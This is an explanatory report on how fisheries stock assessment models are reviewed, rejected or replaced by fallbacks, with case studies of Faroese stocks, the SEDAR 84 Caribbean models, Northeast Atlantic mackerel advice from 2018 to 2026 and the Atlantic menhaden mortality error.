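Once the tests are done, reviewers decide whether managers can use the model. Punt and colleagues (2020) compared seven jurisdictions in *When are model-based stock assessments rejected for use in management* and found that none had a formal quantitative rule for rejecting an assessment. Reviewers may find a model unsatisfactory even if it uses all the available data.

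When reviewers reject a model, managers still need a catch limit for the next year's fishing, so they set it with another method, called the fallback. The useful comparison is therefore between the proposed model and the fallback, and a poor model may still be the better of the two. Reviewers can make this comparison only if they know what the fallback would be.

### Why reviewers reject a model

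Reviewers rejected the assessment of Georges Bank cod, off New England, because of its retrospective pattern. This fault matters more than most because it affects the latest estimate, which determines the catch limit. If Mohn's rho for biomass is 1, the latest estimate has on average been twice what later data support. A manager who means to take 10% of the stock then takes 20%.

The problem with the model for vermilion rockfish, a Pacific species, was its extreme sensitivity to assumptions. Such a model may contain no mistakes. The data may be too weak to show which assumptions are right, in which case whoever picks the settings is in effect picking the catch limit. An ensemble can help if the results are fairly close together, but it helps much less if they range from a healthy stock to a depleted one.

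Reviewers can also compare a model with independent evidence. For Pacific sanddab, a small flatfish, survey biomass was 4 to 22 times the model's estimate. Scientists typically calculate survey biomass by assuming that the net catches every fish in its path, then scaling up to the whole area. Fish that escape the net make the result too low, but the cables in front of a trawl may herd flatfish into the net and make it too high. For the sanddab model to be right, however, the net would have had to catch at least four fish for every one in its path, which is hard to believe.

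The sanddab model may have been too pessimistic. If it had estimated the stock at 1,000 tonnes, a 10% harvest would be 100 tonnes, while the survey would support a harvest of between 400 and 2,200 tonnes. Approving a model like that could deprive a fleet of most of its catch with little benefit to the fish.

The assessment of stripetail rockfish, also from the Pacific, could not determine the stock's absolute size. This problem is common where fishing has been light. If boats take 100 tonnes a year and the survey index stays level, the stock could be 5,000 tonnes or 500,000. The data rule out only a stock so small that the catch would have visibly reduced it. Rejecting such a model therefore doesn't imply that the fish are in danger, and they may be in better condition than many stocks with approved assessments.

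Writing one numerical rule for all these cases would be difficult. A limit on rho is easy to state, but it is harder to say how far a model and a survey may disagree before the model fails, because the survey has errors of its own. If the decision is left to reviewers' discretion, however, they can demand more of a result they dislike, and an outsider would struggle to tell. Punt and colleagues recommend general practices to make the decision less subjective and to guide the advice that follows a rejection.

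### Verdicts between yes and no

Reviewers can accept part of an assessment and reject the rest. If a model shows convincingly that a stock has grown for 20 years but not how large it is, they can accept the trend and reject the tonnage. ICES made a similar compromise in 2024, when it adopted a model of North Sea horse mackerel although participants could not reliably estimate FMSY. Partial acceptance keeps the results that the data support, but catch limits are set in tonnes, so managers have to get the missing part from another source.

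Another option is to accept the model and demand a larger safety margin, as happened with the 2015 assessment of Pacific mackerel. One common way to calculate a margin starts from the catch above which overfishing would occur. Managers choose how large a chance of exceeding the true value of that catch they will tolerate, and scientists choose a figure for how uncertain the estimate is. The limit is then

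limit = estimated overfishing level × e^(zσ)

where σ is the standard error of the estimate on a logarithmic scale, and z is the point on the normal curve that matches the chosen chance. For a 45% chance z is −0.126, and for a 30% chance it is −0.524. The table shows the limit as a share of the estimated overfishing level.

| Uncertainty (σ) | 45% chance of overfishing | 30% chance of overfishing |
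|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 96% | 83% |
| 0.72 | 91% | 69% |
| 1.44 | 83% | 47% |

If managers tolerate a 45% chance of overfishing, doubling the uncertainty from 0.36 to 0.72 lowers the catch limit by only about 4%, which would do little to protect a stock that is half the estimated size. The formula also assumes that the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, which isn't true of a model with a strong retrospective pattern. A larger margin therefore suits a model that reviewers consider sound but imprecise. Reviewers can also use it to avoid a difficult rejection, since everyone still gets a model and the limit hardly changes.

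If a model errs consistently in one direction, analysts can correct the latest estimate before anyone uses it, usually by dividing it by one plus rho. This works only while the bias stays the same. In the assessment of hake off Spain and Portugal, rho doubled between 2017 and 2020. The correction would have raised the estimate by 39% in 2017 and by 127% in 2020, so a correction fixed in 2017 would have been much too small three years later.

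The correction also doesn't address the cause of the pattern. If unrecorded catch caused the hake pattern, as analysts suspected, raising the biomass estimate would have given managers a reason to allow more fishing when boats were already catching more than the records showed.

### Choosing a fallback

The simplest fallback is to keep the old catch limit, which needs no new analysis and gives fishing companies some stability. But that limit reflects the stock as it was several years ago, and it becomes less relevant to the current stock the longer it stays in force. A compute threshold also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. Regulators who keep either number after rejecting a new model are therefore still making a decision about risk.

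Managers can instead ask for a rerun of the last approved model with new data. This takes account of recent catches and surveys, and reviewers have already examined the method. It makes sense when analysts proposed an ambitious replacement that did not work. But the approved model may have faults of its own, perhaps the ones that prompted the replacement. Managers also cannot use this option if reviewers have just rejected an update of the approved model.

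A third possibility is "plan B", a simple survey-based rule that scientists prepare before the review. A typical rule compares the average survey index of the last two years with the average of the three years before, and changes the catch in proportion. If the average fell from 80 to 60, a catch of 10,000 tonnes would become 7,500. Many such rules also cap the change from one year to the next, so that a single odd survey doesn't close a fishery. With a cap of 20%, the new catch would be 8,000 tonnes.

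ICES can also move a stock to a lower category, for example from category 1, which uses a full model, to category 3, which uses simpler trends. The calculation may be much the same as in plan B. Because the categories provide methods for stocks in general, analysts don't have to invent one under pressure when a model is rejected.

Punt and colleagues found that a simpler method isn't always more cautious. The survey rule can be less cautious because it starts from recent catches. If boats have been taking twice what the stock can support and the index is level, the rule lets them continue. It also has no equivalent of Blim. If the rejected model had put the stock below its trigger and allowed 5,000 tonnes, every version of the fallback in the example above would allow a larger catch.

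When the fallback and the model give different catch limits, some people have a reason to attack the model. A fishing company that expects 8,000 tonnes from the fallback and 5,000 from the model gains from a rejection, whatever it thinks of the diagnostics. Campaign groups gain from a rejection when the fallback is stricter. Making the fallback more cautious would weaken the companies' motive but strengthen the campaigners'. It is probably better to settle the fallback and the grounds for using it before anyone knows the results.

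### The Faroese triggers

ICES did this in 2022 for cod, haddock and saithe around the Faroe Islands. All three assessments had retrospective patterns, so ICES called an inter-benchmark, a review held between full benchmarks. Participants tried adding the number of fish caught at each age in the current year, which reduced the patterns but didn't remove them. They also found other problems in the assessments, and fixing those helped too. They then recalculated the reference points.

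They also prepared a category 3 assessment for each stock in case the problem returned with the 2022 data. ICES recommended switching to it only if the full model failed on both the confidence interval and Mohn's rho. The group running the models would then not have to argue about whether a bad pattern justified switching, and would already have a replacement.

Requiring both conditions makes an imprecise model harder to reject than a precise one. If the full run gives 100,000 tonnes and every shortened run gives 140,000, rho is 0.40, which is above the usual limits. A model with an interval from 80,000 to 125,000 tonnes would trigger the fallback, while one with an interval from 60,000 to 165,000 would stay in use, although it has the same bias and gives managers less information.

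The triggers also cover only one kind of failure. In the simulations by Kapur and colleagues, rho detected few of the models with deliberate errors, so a Faroese model could stay within the guidelines and still be wrong. A fuller plan might add a trigger for a large gap between the model's estimates and an independent survey, as with the sanddab, but every extra trigger raises the chance of dropping a good model.

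### Three Caribbean models

In July 2025 a SEDAR panel met for four days in Fort Lauderdale to review models of three stocks: stoplight parrotfish off St. Croix, yellowtail snapper off St. Thomas and St. John, and yellowtail snapper off Puerto Rico. The panel concluded that none of the models was reliable enough to inform management (SEDAR 2025). It answered "unknown" for all three stocks when asked whether they were overfished and whether overfishing was occurring.

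The reviewers' main concern was that the data were too thin for such a complex model, though they had no objection to the widely used software, Stock Synthesis. The analysts assumed that stoplight parrotfish can live for 30 years, but the usable catch record began only in 2012. They had five years of survey data, and the lengths of commercially caught fish came from just 66 sampled trips. With so few samples, they had to pool the lengths from all years, which hid any change in fish size over time.

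The parrotfish model could not fit both the catches and the survey. The panel therefore asked for one run that followed the reported catches fairly closely, with a standard error of 0.3, and another that followed them loosely, with a standard error of 2. Stock Synthesis applies these errors on a logarithmic scale, so at the 95% level the tighter setting allows the true catch to be up to about 1.8 times the reported figure. The looser one allows about 50 times, so the catch record hardly constrains the model. The loose run also had to estimate the fish's growth to converge. One run showed an overfished stock and the other an underfished one.

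The verdict on the snapper models depended more on judgement. All three runs for St. Thomas and St. John suggested that the stock was neither overfished nor undergoing overfishing, and all four for Puerto Rico ended near the management target. But their estimates for the past differed, and restarting the searches from different values did not reliably give the same answer. The two surveys around St. Thomas and St. John also conflicted, and one covered water down to 30 metres, while most of the fishing is between 30 and 65 metres.

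The runs also shared assumptions, which makes their agreement less impressive. The analysts had fixed steepness at 0.99, which means that even a badly depleted stock would produce almost as many young fish as an unfished one. They argued that young fish may arrive from elsewhere, so local spawning matters less. The panel replied that the assumption could make the stocks seem more productive than they are. The analysts had also separated the two snapper stocks for administrative reasons, and the panel thought they should have looked harder at whether the two were really one.

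Some of the faults were ordinary mistakes. The analysts had included two sexes in the snapper models when they meant to use one, and had entered the survey errors in the wrong units. They corrected both mistakes during the meeting but didn't rerun the full set of diagnostics. At the panel's suggestion, they also built a combined snapper model. It converged on the second attempt, and the panel called it a promising first step. This work was useful, but it meant that reviewers spent part of a four-day review helping to develop a model.

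In *SEDAR 84 Caribbean Yellowtail Snapper and Stoplight Parrotfish Peer Review Report*, one of three separate reports by CIE reviewers, Jardim (2025) questioned whether the parrotfish needed a full assessment. About 30 people with spearguns fish for them off St. Croix. He recommended tracking the average length of the fish in the catch and their abundance in surveys, and testing harvest control rules based on those two measures. In *Independent Peer Review Report for SEDAR 84*, Chong (2025) also found the models sensitive to assumptions about growth and the accuracy of the catch data.

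A simpler method might not have been used either. Nogueira notes in *SEDAR 84 CIE Reviewer Report* that managers did not use the data-limited assessment from 2016. Even an accepted parrotfish model would have been awkward to apply, because managers set limits for a group of species using two indicators, stoplight and redtail parrotfish, and the review covered only one of them. Jardim complained that he could not judge whether the results were fit for management without understanding how the management worked. He wanted SEDAR to review the data, the assessment and the management together.

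Unlike the Faroese group, the Caribbean analysts had not prepared an alternative. The default was to return to the previous approach, which used ratios calculated from landings. The panel suggested that simpler methods might suit the parrotfish better, but SEDAR's rules did not allow it to produce a replacement assessment.

The decision then passed to the Caribbean council's SSC, which met online from 23 to 25 September 2025. Three of its members, including the review panel's chair, had taken part in the July review. According to the Federal Register (2025), the committee would make recommendations for "finalizing the stock assessments". *SEDAR 84 Stock Assessment Peer Review Discussion* (NOAA Fisheries, 2025), the scientists' presentation to the committee, gave "options on moving forward" and covered the reviewers' main findings, the models from the workshop and staff capacity.

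The committee asked for more model runs for Puerto Rico, where the data covered the longest period. It reviewed these runs from 8 to 10 April 2026, according to the Southeast Fisheries Science Center's *SEFSC Update Report to the CFMC*. It also reviewed the models the analysts had presented to the CIE reviewers the previous summer, and it requested no further work on those for the Virgin Islands. Scientists had submitted the first data papers more than two years earlier, in January 2024. The science center has since turned to alternative methods in a separate project, SEDAR 103.

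## Northeast Atlantic mackerel under repeated review, 2018 to 2026

Northeast Atlantic mackerel spawn west of Ireland and feed in the Norwegian Sea, around Iceland and as far west as Greenland. Surveying the whole stock would be difficult and expensive, so scientists estimate its size from several incomplete sources of data, which often conflict. ICES has reviewed the assessment method twice since 2018, and both times its next catch advice differed from its previous advice by hundreds of thousands of tonnes.

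In autumn 2018 ICES advised fleets to catch no more than 318,403 tonnes of mackerel in 2019, 42% less than it had advised for 2018. It warned that the result was sensitive to some of the data. In May 2019 it raised the figure to 770,358 tonnes, mainly because scientists had changed how the model used data from one set of tags.

### The 2019 review of the tagging data

The scientists who assess the stock asked for the review themselves. ICES's *Reviewing stock assessment methods for Northeast Atlantic mackerel* (2019) explains that radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags influenced the 2018 result much more than the 2017 result, although the scientists had added only one year of data. *Interbenchmark Workshop on the assessment of northeast Atlantic mackerel (IBPNEAMac)* (Nielsen, Campbell and colleagues, 2019) reports that the scientists felt ill prepared to explain this change. ICES therefore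 held an inter-benchmark, with meetings in December 2018 and March 2019.

Researchers inject a tag into the belly of a live mackerel and release it. Scanners in processing factories then detect tags in the landed catch. Suppose researchers tag 10,000 fish, and a year later the scanners check a million fish and detect 10 tags. One fish in 100,000 carries a tag, so the stock contains about a billion fish. If half the tags have fallen out, the scanners detect only five, and the same calculation gives 2 billion.

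Factories found fewer old tags than the model predicted. The model had recaptures from up to six years after release for fish tagged in 2011, but only from the first year or so for fish tagged in 2016. The missing tags therefore made the stock look larger in the earlier years, creating a false decline. In trial runs, tags disappeared at a rate of about 0.13 a year. At that rate, estimates based on recaptures after five years overstate the stock by 92%, and those based on recaptures after one year overstate it by 14%. An unchanged stock could appear to have shrunk by about 40%.

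Nobody could establish the cause. Female trout can lose up to 40% of their tags when they spawn, and mackerel might too. But the pattern was weaker when participants looked at each recapture area separately, which suggested that tagged fish had not mixed evenly with the rest. The external reviewers pointed out that misread ages could produce a similar pattern. Experienced readers agreed on the age of older mackerel only about 41% of the time.

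The group removed the doubtful data. It kept a tag only if researchers had released the fish in 2013 or later, when it was at least five years old, and a factory had found the tag within two years of release. Fewer factories, covering a smaller area, had scanned for the earlier tags. This left 49 of the 208 data points, but they contained about 85% of the recaptured tags.

The model treated each combination of release year, age and recapture year as a separate observation, so every new year of recaptures added observations and gave the tags more influence without making them more accurate. In the 2018 assessment, leaving out the tags had a much larger effect than leaving out any of the surveys.

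The group also stopped assuming that catch records were equally accurate for every age. Catches of the youngest mackerel are mostly discards, which only some countries report. Once the model allowed larger errors for those ages, it fit the catches of older fish more closely, and the surveys and tags had less influence.

| | 2018 method | 2019 method |
|---|---|---|
| SSB in the latest year | Just above 2 million t | Just under 4 million t |
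| Trend | Falling since 2011 | Rising from 2012 to 2015, then falling |
| Trigger | 2.57 million t | 2.50 million t |
| FMSY | 0.21 | 0.23 |

The estimated stock had nearly doubled but the trigger had barely changed, so it moved from below the trigger to well above it. ICES could then apply the full FMSY, so the advised catch rose by a factor of 2.4, proportionally more than the biomass.

### Who disagreed in 2019

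The fishing industry took part in the analysis. Seven of the 30 listed participants came from fishing companies or their associations. A scientist from the Danish producers' organisation reran the assessment with shorter tagging series, and the Scottish Pelagic Fishermen's Association led a study of the apparent survival of tagged fish.

The three external reviewers considered the new method the best available, but called the data cuts a pragmatic short-term solution. They recommended putting two tags in each fish so that researchers could count the fish that had lost one. They also complained that nobody had clearly defined their role or given them an organised set of documents. They could not assess the work on recruitment and survey bias because nobody presented it at the March meeting. They noted that the group had tested the tagging data thoroughly but paid less attention to natural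 mortality.

One participant, Jens Christian Holst, wrote a minority statement arguing that the new model still severely underestimated the stock. The model estimated "survival" at about 40% for fish with the older steel tags and 10% for those with RFID tags, yet an experiment had found no difference between the two tagging methods. Assuming the same survival for both would have made the estimated stock about 2.5 times as large. Holst also suspected that natural mortality had risen.

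The group replied that "survival" was a misleading name, because the number also included the effects of lost tags and errors in the scanning records. The version with a single survival rate fitted the data badly and had a strong retrospective bias. Natural mortality was not in the terms of reference, and nobody had brought an analysis of it.

Later estimates support part of Holst's case. ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1–8 and 14, and in Division 9.a* (2024) notes that recent assessments had repeatedly raised SSB estimates for 2010 to 2020. This does not prove he was right about the tags, since a stock can be larger than estimated for other reasons.

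### The 2025 benchmark

A full benchmark in March 2025 reopened several of these questions. The old model used a natural mortality of 0.15 for every age and year, a figure from tagging studies in the early 1980s. ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14 and in divisions 9.a* (2025) lists the main changes:

- Natural mortality now varies with age.
- The model uses the RFID tags as an index of abundance at each age instead of fitting individual recapture figures.
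- The assessment starts in 1998 and leaves out fish younger than two.

The 2019 group had considered a tagging index but rejected it because the results depended on how scientists calculated the index and the residuals showed a pattern over time. The group had also excluded fish tagged before the age of five, whereas the new index includes fish from the age of two.

The benchmark raised the estimates of past stock size. The researchers Espen Johnsen and Are Salthaug told the trade news site FiskerForum that the main reason was an increase in assumed natural mortality. If more fish die naturally, the stock must have been larger to supply the recorded catches.

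The reference points changed too, and by much more than in earlier reviews.

| | 2017 | 2019 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blim (million t) | 1.94 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 3.07 |
| Trigger (million t) | 2.57 | 2.50 | 2.58 | 4.12 |
| FMSY | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.191 |

Blim rose because scientists derive it from the model's estimates of past stock size. They now set it at the lowest stock size that has produced good recruitment, based on 2002, 2004 and 2005. If a new method raises the stock estimates for those years, Blim usually rises too. The trigger is Blim plus a margin for uncertainty, which the benchmark widened from 29% to 34%.

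In 2024 ICES estimated SSB at 2,774,753 tonnes, above both the trigger and Blim. Its 2025 estimate was 2,740,823 tonnes, only 1% lower, but now below both. The stock had declined, but the two estimates came from different models, and the benchmark had raised the estimates by roughly the same amount as the decline. A regulator could have the same difficulty with a compute threshold if both the threshold and the measurement came from the same model of algorithmic efficiency.

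### Why the advice fell by 70%

For 2026 ICES advised a catch of no more than 174,357 tonnes, down 70% from 576,958 tonnes for 2025. It gave three causes:

- The stock had declined.
- The benchmark had changed the perception of the stock.
- The stock was below Blim, so ICES had to advise a lower fishing mortality to give it a 50% chance of being above Blim in 2027.

ICES did not say how much each cause contributed, but its catch scenarios allow a rough calculation. Because the stock was below the trigger, the harvest control rule reduced F in proportion:

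F = 0.191 × 2,740,823 / 4,119,337 = 0.127

According to the forecast, that rate would give a catch of 299,010 tonnes. The first row of the table below applies the old FMSY to the new stock estimate, which ICES would not do because the two come from different models. The catch in that row is interpolated between ICES's published scenarios.

| Basis | F | Catch in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Old FMSY | 0.26 | About 583,000 t |
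| New FMSY | 0.191 | 435,390 t |
| Reduced because SSB is below the trigger | 0.127 | 299,010 t |
| Reduced again for a 50% chance of exceeding Blim | 0.072 | 174,357 t |

At the old fishing rate, the catch would have been almost the same as the year before, because the benchmark's higher estimates offset the stock's decline. The benchmark also lowered FMSY, which reduced the catch by about 148,000 tonnes. The catch fell by another 136,000 tonnes because the stock was below the trigger, a result of both the stock's decline and the benchmark's higher trigger. Rebuilding the stock above Blim required a final cut of 125,000 tonnes. As with any bridging analysis, these amounts depend on the order of the steps.

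The final cut was necessary because a catch of 299,010 tonnes would have left SSB at 2,964,353 tonnes in 2027, with a 57% chance of being below Blim. A catch of 174,357 tonnes brought forecast SSB almost exactly to Blim.

ICES also came close to advising a zero catch. With no fishing, the forecast SSB for 2027 was only 5% above Blim. Fish aged two and three made up more than 40% of that SSB, and their numbers were assumed from past recruitment. If scientists had assumed about 12% fewer of them, the forecast would have been below Blim even without fishing, and under the rule ICES would have advised a zero catch.

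This makes PelAC's complaint about the drafting group more important than it might seem. The expert group had used recruitment from 2014 onwards, and the drafting group changed the start year to 2017. ICES chose the later period to reflect the stock's recent low productivity, following its guidelines for stocks below Blim, and that period may well be more realistic.

Members of the Pelagic Advisory Council (PelAC) accepted that the stock was in trouble and, in *PelAC Fishing Opportunities 2026* (2025), asked the European Commission to study the social and economic effects of the cuts. The chair of NAPA, a group that campaigns for sustainable pelagic fishing, called the advice "shocking – but not surprising", according to FiskerForum. She said that catches had exceeded the advice by more than a million tonnes over five years. ICES figures for 2020 to 2024 show a total excess of about 1.02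 million tonnes, which supports her claim.

### Why catches exceed the advice

Mackerel moved north in the early 2000s in search of colder water, and countries that had caught few of them began to fish for them. Iceland's catch rose from 363 tonnes in 2005 to 159,263 tonnes in 2011, and the Faroese catch rose from 14,062 tonnes in 2009 to 122,050 tonnes in 2011. The coastal states have not agreed since then on how to divide the stock. Each sets its own quota, and catches have exceeded the scientific advice by 39% on average since 2010.

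| Year | Advised catch (t) | Actual catch (t) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 550,948 | 1,023,779 | 86% |
| 2019 | 770,358 | 838,441 | 9% |
| 2020 | 922,064 | 1,031,828 | 12% |
| 2021 | 852,284 | 1,082,656 | 27% |
| 2022 | 794,920 | 1,046,702 | 32% |
| 2023 | 782,066 | 1,056,526 | 35% |
| 2024 | 739,386 | 897,701 | 21% |
| 2025 | 576,958 | 755,143 (estimate) | 31% |

The excess in 2019 was small in large part because the review raised the advised catch. Fleets caught 2.6 times the 318,403 tonnes that ICES had originally advised for that year.

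The overshoot also weakens the scientific basis for the limit. ICES warned in 2024 that scientists had calculated FMSY assuming catches would match the advice, and that fishing at that rate may not be precautionary if catches are consistently higher.

In December 2025 the Faroe Islands, Iceland, Norway and the United Kingdom agreed on a total catch of 299,010 tonnes for 2026, the result of the harvest control rule before the final cut to rebuild the stock. Under the *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025), the four would take 79.45% of the total, or about 237,600 tonnes. Their quotas alone were 36% above the catch ICES had advised for all countries combined.

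Russia set its own quota at 67,548 tonnes, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026). Together with the four states' quotas, this came to more than 299,010 tonnes, not counting any EU catch. In August 2026 the North East Atlantic Fisheries Commission began limiting Russia's catch in international waters to 1,495 tonnes.

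The EU accepted the 70% cut in December. In March 2026, without an agreement with other countries on a deeper cut, it switched to a 48% cut, according to Agence Europe's *EU limits reduction in mackerel fishing quotas in 2026 in North-East Atlantic* (2026). A 48% cut from the previous year's advice leaves the same 299,010 tonnes.

The four states also asked ICES to evaluate a new long-term strategy. The strategies ICES had tested in 2020 were no longer precautionary because of the benchmark's new reference points, changes to the assessment and years of high catches. The states wanted the evaluation to include scenarios in which catches were always 10%, 20% or 30% above the advice. In a separate request, ICES's *Joint request HCRs Atlantic mackerel*, the same four states and Greenland asked for tests of rebuilding rules that would allow some fishing even if the stock was below safe limits.

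### The 2026 advice, a doubling and a cut

On 30 September 2026 ICES advised a catch of just under 352,000 tonnes for 2027. Jonassen (2026), in *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles*, reports a 102% increase and attributes it to the spawning stock's recovery above the "precautionary limit". Havforskningsinstituttet, Norway's marine research institute, calls it the critical limit, which fits Blim better. Its *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026) puts the stock only just above that limit and notes that this makes a big difference to the advice.

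The difference is large because ICES no longer has to advise an extra cut to rebuild the stock once SSB is above Blim. Under the 2025 reference points, the rule allows an F of 0.142 for a stock exactly at Blim, about twice the 0.072 that ICES advised for 2026. A small rise in estimated SSB can therefore double the advised catch. The new advice is only 18% above the 299,010 tonnes that the rule would have allowed a year earlier without the rebuilding requirement.

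The stock itself also showed signs of a modest improvement. The *IESSNS survey report 2026 PRELIMINARY* (2026), which covers the summer survey of the Nordic Seas, reports increases of 10% and 36% in the survey's indices, from a very low level in 2025. Two-year-old fish were among the most abundant. An AFP report, Lecourrier.vn's *Maquereau : les scientifiques recommandent une baisse des captures de 11% dans l'Atlantique* (2026), attributes the higher advice to slightly more biomass than expected and twice as many fish over two years old. It also gives ICES's estimate that SSB fell from nearly 13 million tonnes in 2014 to 3 million in 2025. Youen Vermard, a researcher at the French institute Ifremer, said the stock was no longer considered collapsed but was still overfished.

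The industry's response was more positive. *Biologer anbefaler et væsentligt større makrelfiskeri i 2027* (Sørensen, 2026) reports that the head of Polar Seafood Greenland was happy. *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (Strong, 2026) reports that British fishermen and processors welcomed the increase but called for a wider international agreement on managing the stock.

Strong described the advice as a doubling, while NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) reported a cut of 11%. Both were correct. The advice was twice the 174,357 tonnes that ICES had recommended for 2026, but 11% below the catch it expected that year, which works out at about 396,000 tonnes. Fleets would have to catch less in 2027 to follow the new advice because they were on course to take more than twice the advised amount in 2026.

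## How well the reviews work

The evidence on how well review works is indirect, such as how far approved assessments of the same stock disagree and which errors the reviewers missed. The best test would compare fisheries whose models were reviewed by outside experts with similar fisheries whose models were not, but no comparable unreviewed group exists. The stocks that managers never send to a full review tend to have less data, so their estimates would probably be worse whether or not anyone reviewed them.

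### How far approved assessments disagree

If reviewed models measured a stock reliably, successive assessments would give similar figures for the same past year. In *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments*, Ralston, Punt and colleagues (2011) checked this using 81 assessments of 17 stocks off the US west coast. They left out updates because the rules limit how far an update can move from the last full assessment.

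The logarithms of a stock's biomass estimates for a given year varied around their average with a standard deviation of 0.36, with all the stocks pooled over the latest 20 years of data. This is equivalent to a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a share of the mean) of 37%. The models' own margins of error implied an average of only 18%.

| Stock | Full assessments | Variation the latest model reported | Variation among assessments |
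|---|---|---|---|
| Darkblotched rockfish | 3 | 13% | 10% |
| Pacific sardine | 3 | 41% | 21% |
| Pacific whiting (hake) | 15 | 28% | 29% |
| Canary rockfish | 8 | 15% | 39% |
| Shortspine thornyhead | 3 | 9% | 116% |
| All 17 stocks | 81 | 18% (average) | 37% (pooled) |

If a stock's assessments average 100,000 tonnes, a spread of 0.36 means that about a third of them fall below 70,000 or above 143,000 tonnes. Assessments differed widely even when the data were good. Pacific whiting was one of the best-studied stocks on the coast, and its 15 assessments put the 1985 spawning biomass anywhere from 1.2 to 5.9 million tonnes.

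Shortspine thornyhead had one of the smallest reported errors but by far the largest disagreement between assessments. The 2005 assessment gave a very different biomass estimate, mainly because new information suggested that the gear caught fewer of the largest fish. The earlier models had not included that possibility in their margins of error.

These figures don't show whether review helps, because the spread grows whether a panel corrects a bad model or replaces a good one with a worse one. Ralston and colleagues list a change of reviewers among the causes of disagreement, along with new data, software and analysts, but they did not separate the effects. Close agreement wouldn't prove much either, since successive models can share a wrong assumption. For this reason, Ralston and colleagues treat 37% as a lower bound on the real uncertainty.

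The Pacific council uses the 0.36 in the formula described earlier to set safety margins. If managers accept a 40% chance of overfishing, the catch limit is 91% of the estimated overfishing level. The council doubles the 0.36 for stocks with less data and quadruples it for those with the least, but these multiples are assumptions. *Estimating among assessment variation in overfishing limits* (2019) points out that the original method counts only errors in biomass, so it can understate the uncertainty of the catch limit. The paper proposes comparing the overfishing limits that successive assessments project.

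### Whether the errors lean one way

A margin for random error gives much less protection if assessments are usually too high. *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries* (Edgar, Bates and colleagues, 2024) looked for such a bias in 986 assessments of 230 stocks. It compared each older assessment's biomass estimate for its own final year, which matters most for the catch limit, with the latest assessment's estimate for that same year, for a total of 756 comparisons. Because few assessments estimate a stock's unfished size, it measured depletion as biomass divided by the highest biomass on record.

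The older assessments overstated this ratio by 11.5% on average, with a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. They were too high for 152 stocks and too low for 77. About 17% of the older estimates were more than 1.5 times the latest estimate, and 8.5% were more than double it. Recent assessments were no less biased than earlier ones, which is disappointing if reviewers are supposed to learn from past mistakes.

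The direction of the error depended on the state of the stock. Compared with assessments made 14 years later, the older estimates were about twice as high for collapsed stocks, but 19% lower for healthy ones. For overfished stocks, the overestimate was concentrated in the last years of each assessment, so stocks that had stayed flat seemed to be recovering, which Edgar and colleagues call "phantom recoveries". After correcting every stock for its past bias, they estimated that 24 of the 230 had collapsed, compared with 13 in the latest assessments. This increase of 11 stocks is the basis for their headline figure of 85% more collapsed stocks.

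Part of the contrast between overfished and healthy stocks could be an artefact of sorting them by the latest assessment. Suppose many stocks are all at 40% of their maximum, and scientists assess each one twice, with independent random errors of 0.36 and no bias. The later estimate will be below 40% for half of the stocks, typically about 30%. The earlier estimates for those stocks will still centre on 40%, so they will look a third too high by comparison. For the other half, the earlier estimates will look 25% too low.

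Edgar and colleagues got similar results when they classified stocks by their status five years before the final year. This check is weak if the status still came from the latest assessment, because a model whose estimate is too low in the final year is often too low five years earlier. The count of collapsed stocks may have the same problem. But sorting cannot explain the average bias of 11.5%, which covers all the stocks.

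The latest assessment may also be wrong. It has the longest run of data, so it is a reasonable standard on average, but a new model can be worse than the one it replaces.

Even the average bias is large enough to cancel the Pacific council's margin. Estimates of biomass, as opposed to the ratio, were 9.8% too high on average. If west coast estimates were equally biased, a limit set at 91.3% of the estimated overfishing level would be 100.2% of the true level (1.098 × 0.913). The chance of overfishing would then be about 50% instead of the 40% managers had chosen.

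Other scientists disagreed about how much should change in response to the study. Froese and Pauly (2024) supported it in *Taking stock of global fisheries*, a commentary that *Science* published with the study, and argued that current models overestimate stocks' productivity and recovery. They were not entirely neutral, since Edgar and colleagues had cited earlier work by Froese for a similar point. However, Ray Hilborn, a fisheries scientist at the University of Washington, said in a news story reposted by Saving Seafood that many of the proposed remedies were "already in place" and that many managers already look back at past estimates. If those managers also correct for the errors they find, some of the bias does not affect the catch limit.

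### The menhaden error

Atlantic menhaden are small, oily fish that striped bass, ospreys and whales eat. One factory on the US east coast turns them into meal and oil, and boats also catch them for bait. In 2025 scientists corrected the assessment's natural mortality rate (M), which had been too high since the 2020 benchmark.

The rate came from a tagging study in the late 1960s. Researchers put metal tags in menhaden, and magnets in the processing plants caught some of the tags. To estimate how many tagged fish the boats landed, analysts need to know what share of the tags the magnets caught. If the magnets caught 60 tags, and that was 60% of those that passed through, the boats landed 100 tagged fish. An analyst who thought the magnets caught 80% would infer only 75. How quickly the tags become rarer shows how fast the fish are dying in total, so if the analyst attributes too few of those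 deaths to fishing, the estimate of M will be too high.

Liljestrand, Wilberg and Schueller made this mistake in a 2019 journal article, which put M at 1.17. The figure therefore passed the journal's review before the benchmark review. Analysts used it again in a 2022 update, on which managers based the catch limit for 2023 to 2025.

The executive summary of *2025 Atlantic Menhaden Stock Assessment Update* (Schueller, Alhale and colleagues, 2025) credits the assessment subcommittee with finding the error, but the body of the report shows that an outside challenge came first. Jerald Ault of the University of Miami and two co-authors had reanalysed the tagging data and submitted a working paper with an M of 0.56. The subcommittee set up a working group, which agreed that the 2019 article had overestimated the magnets' efficiency but rejected the challengers' method of correcting it and settled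 on an M of 0.92.

| Estimate | M | Share of fish that survive natural causes for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 assessment | 0.50 | 61% |
| 2020 benchmark and 2022 update | 1.17 | 31% |
| 2025 update | 0.92 | 40% |
| Ault and Luo's later recommendation | 0.52 | 59% |

The correction lowered the estimated biomass by about 37% on average. The Chesapeake Bay Foundation, a conservation group, concluded that managers had probably set the catch limits far too high. The Menhaden Fisheries Coalition (2025), an industry group, replied that the new model had rescaled the estimates for every year since 1955 and that the stock had not crashed. Both can be right, because a stock can be stable but much smaller than managers believed when they set the limit.

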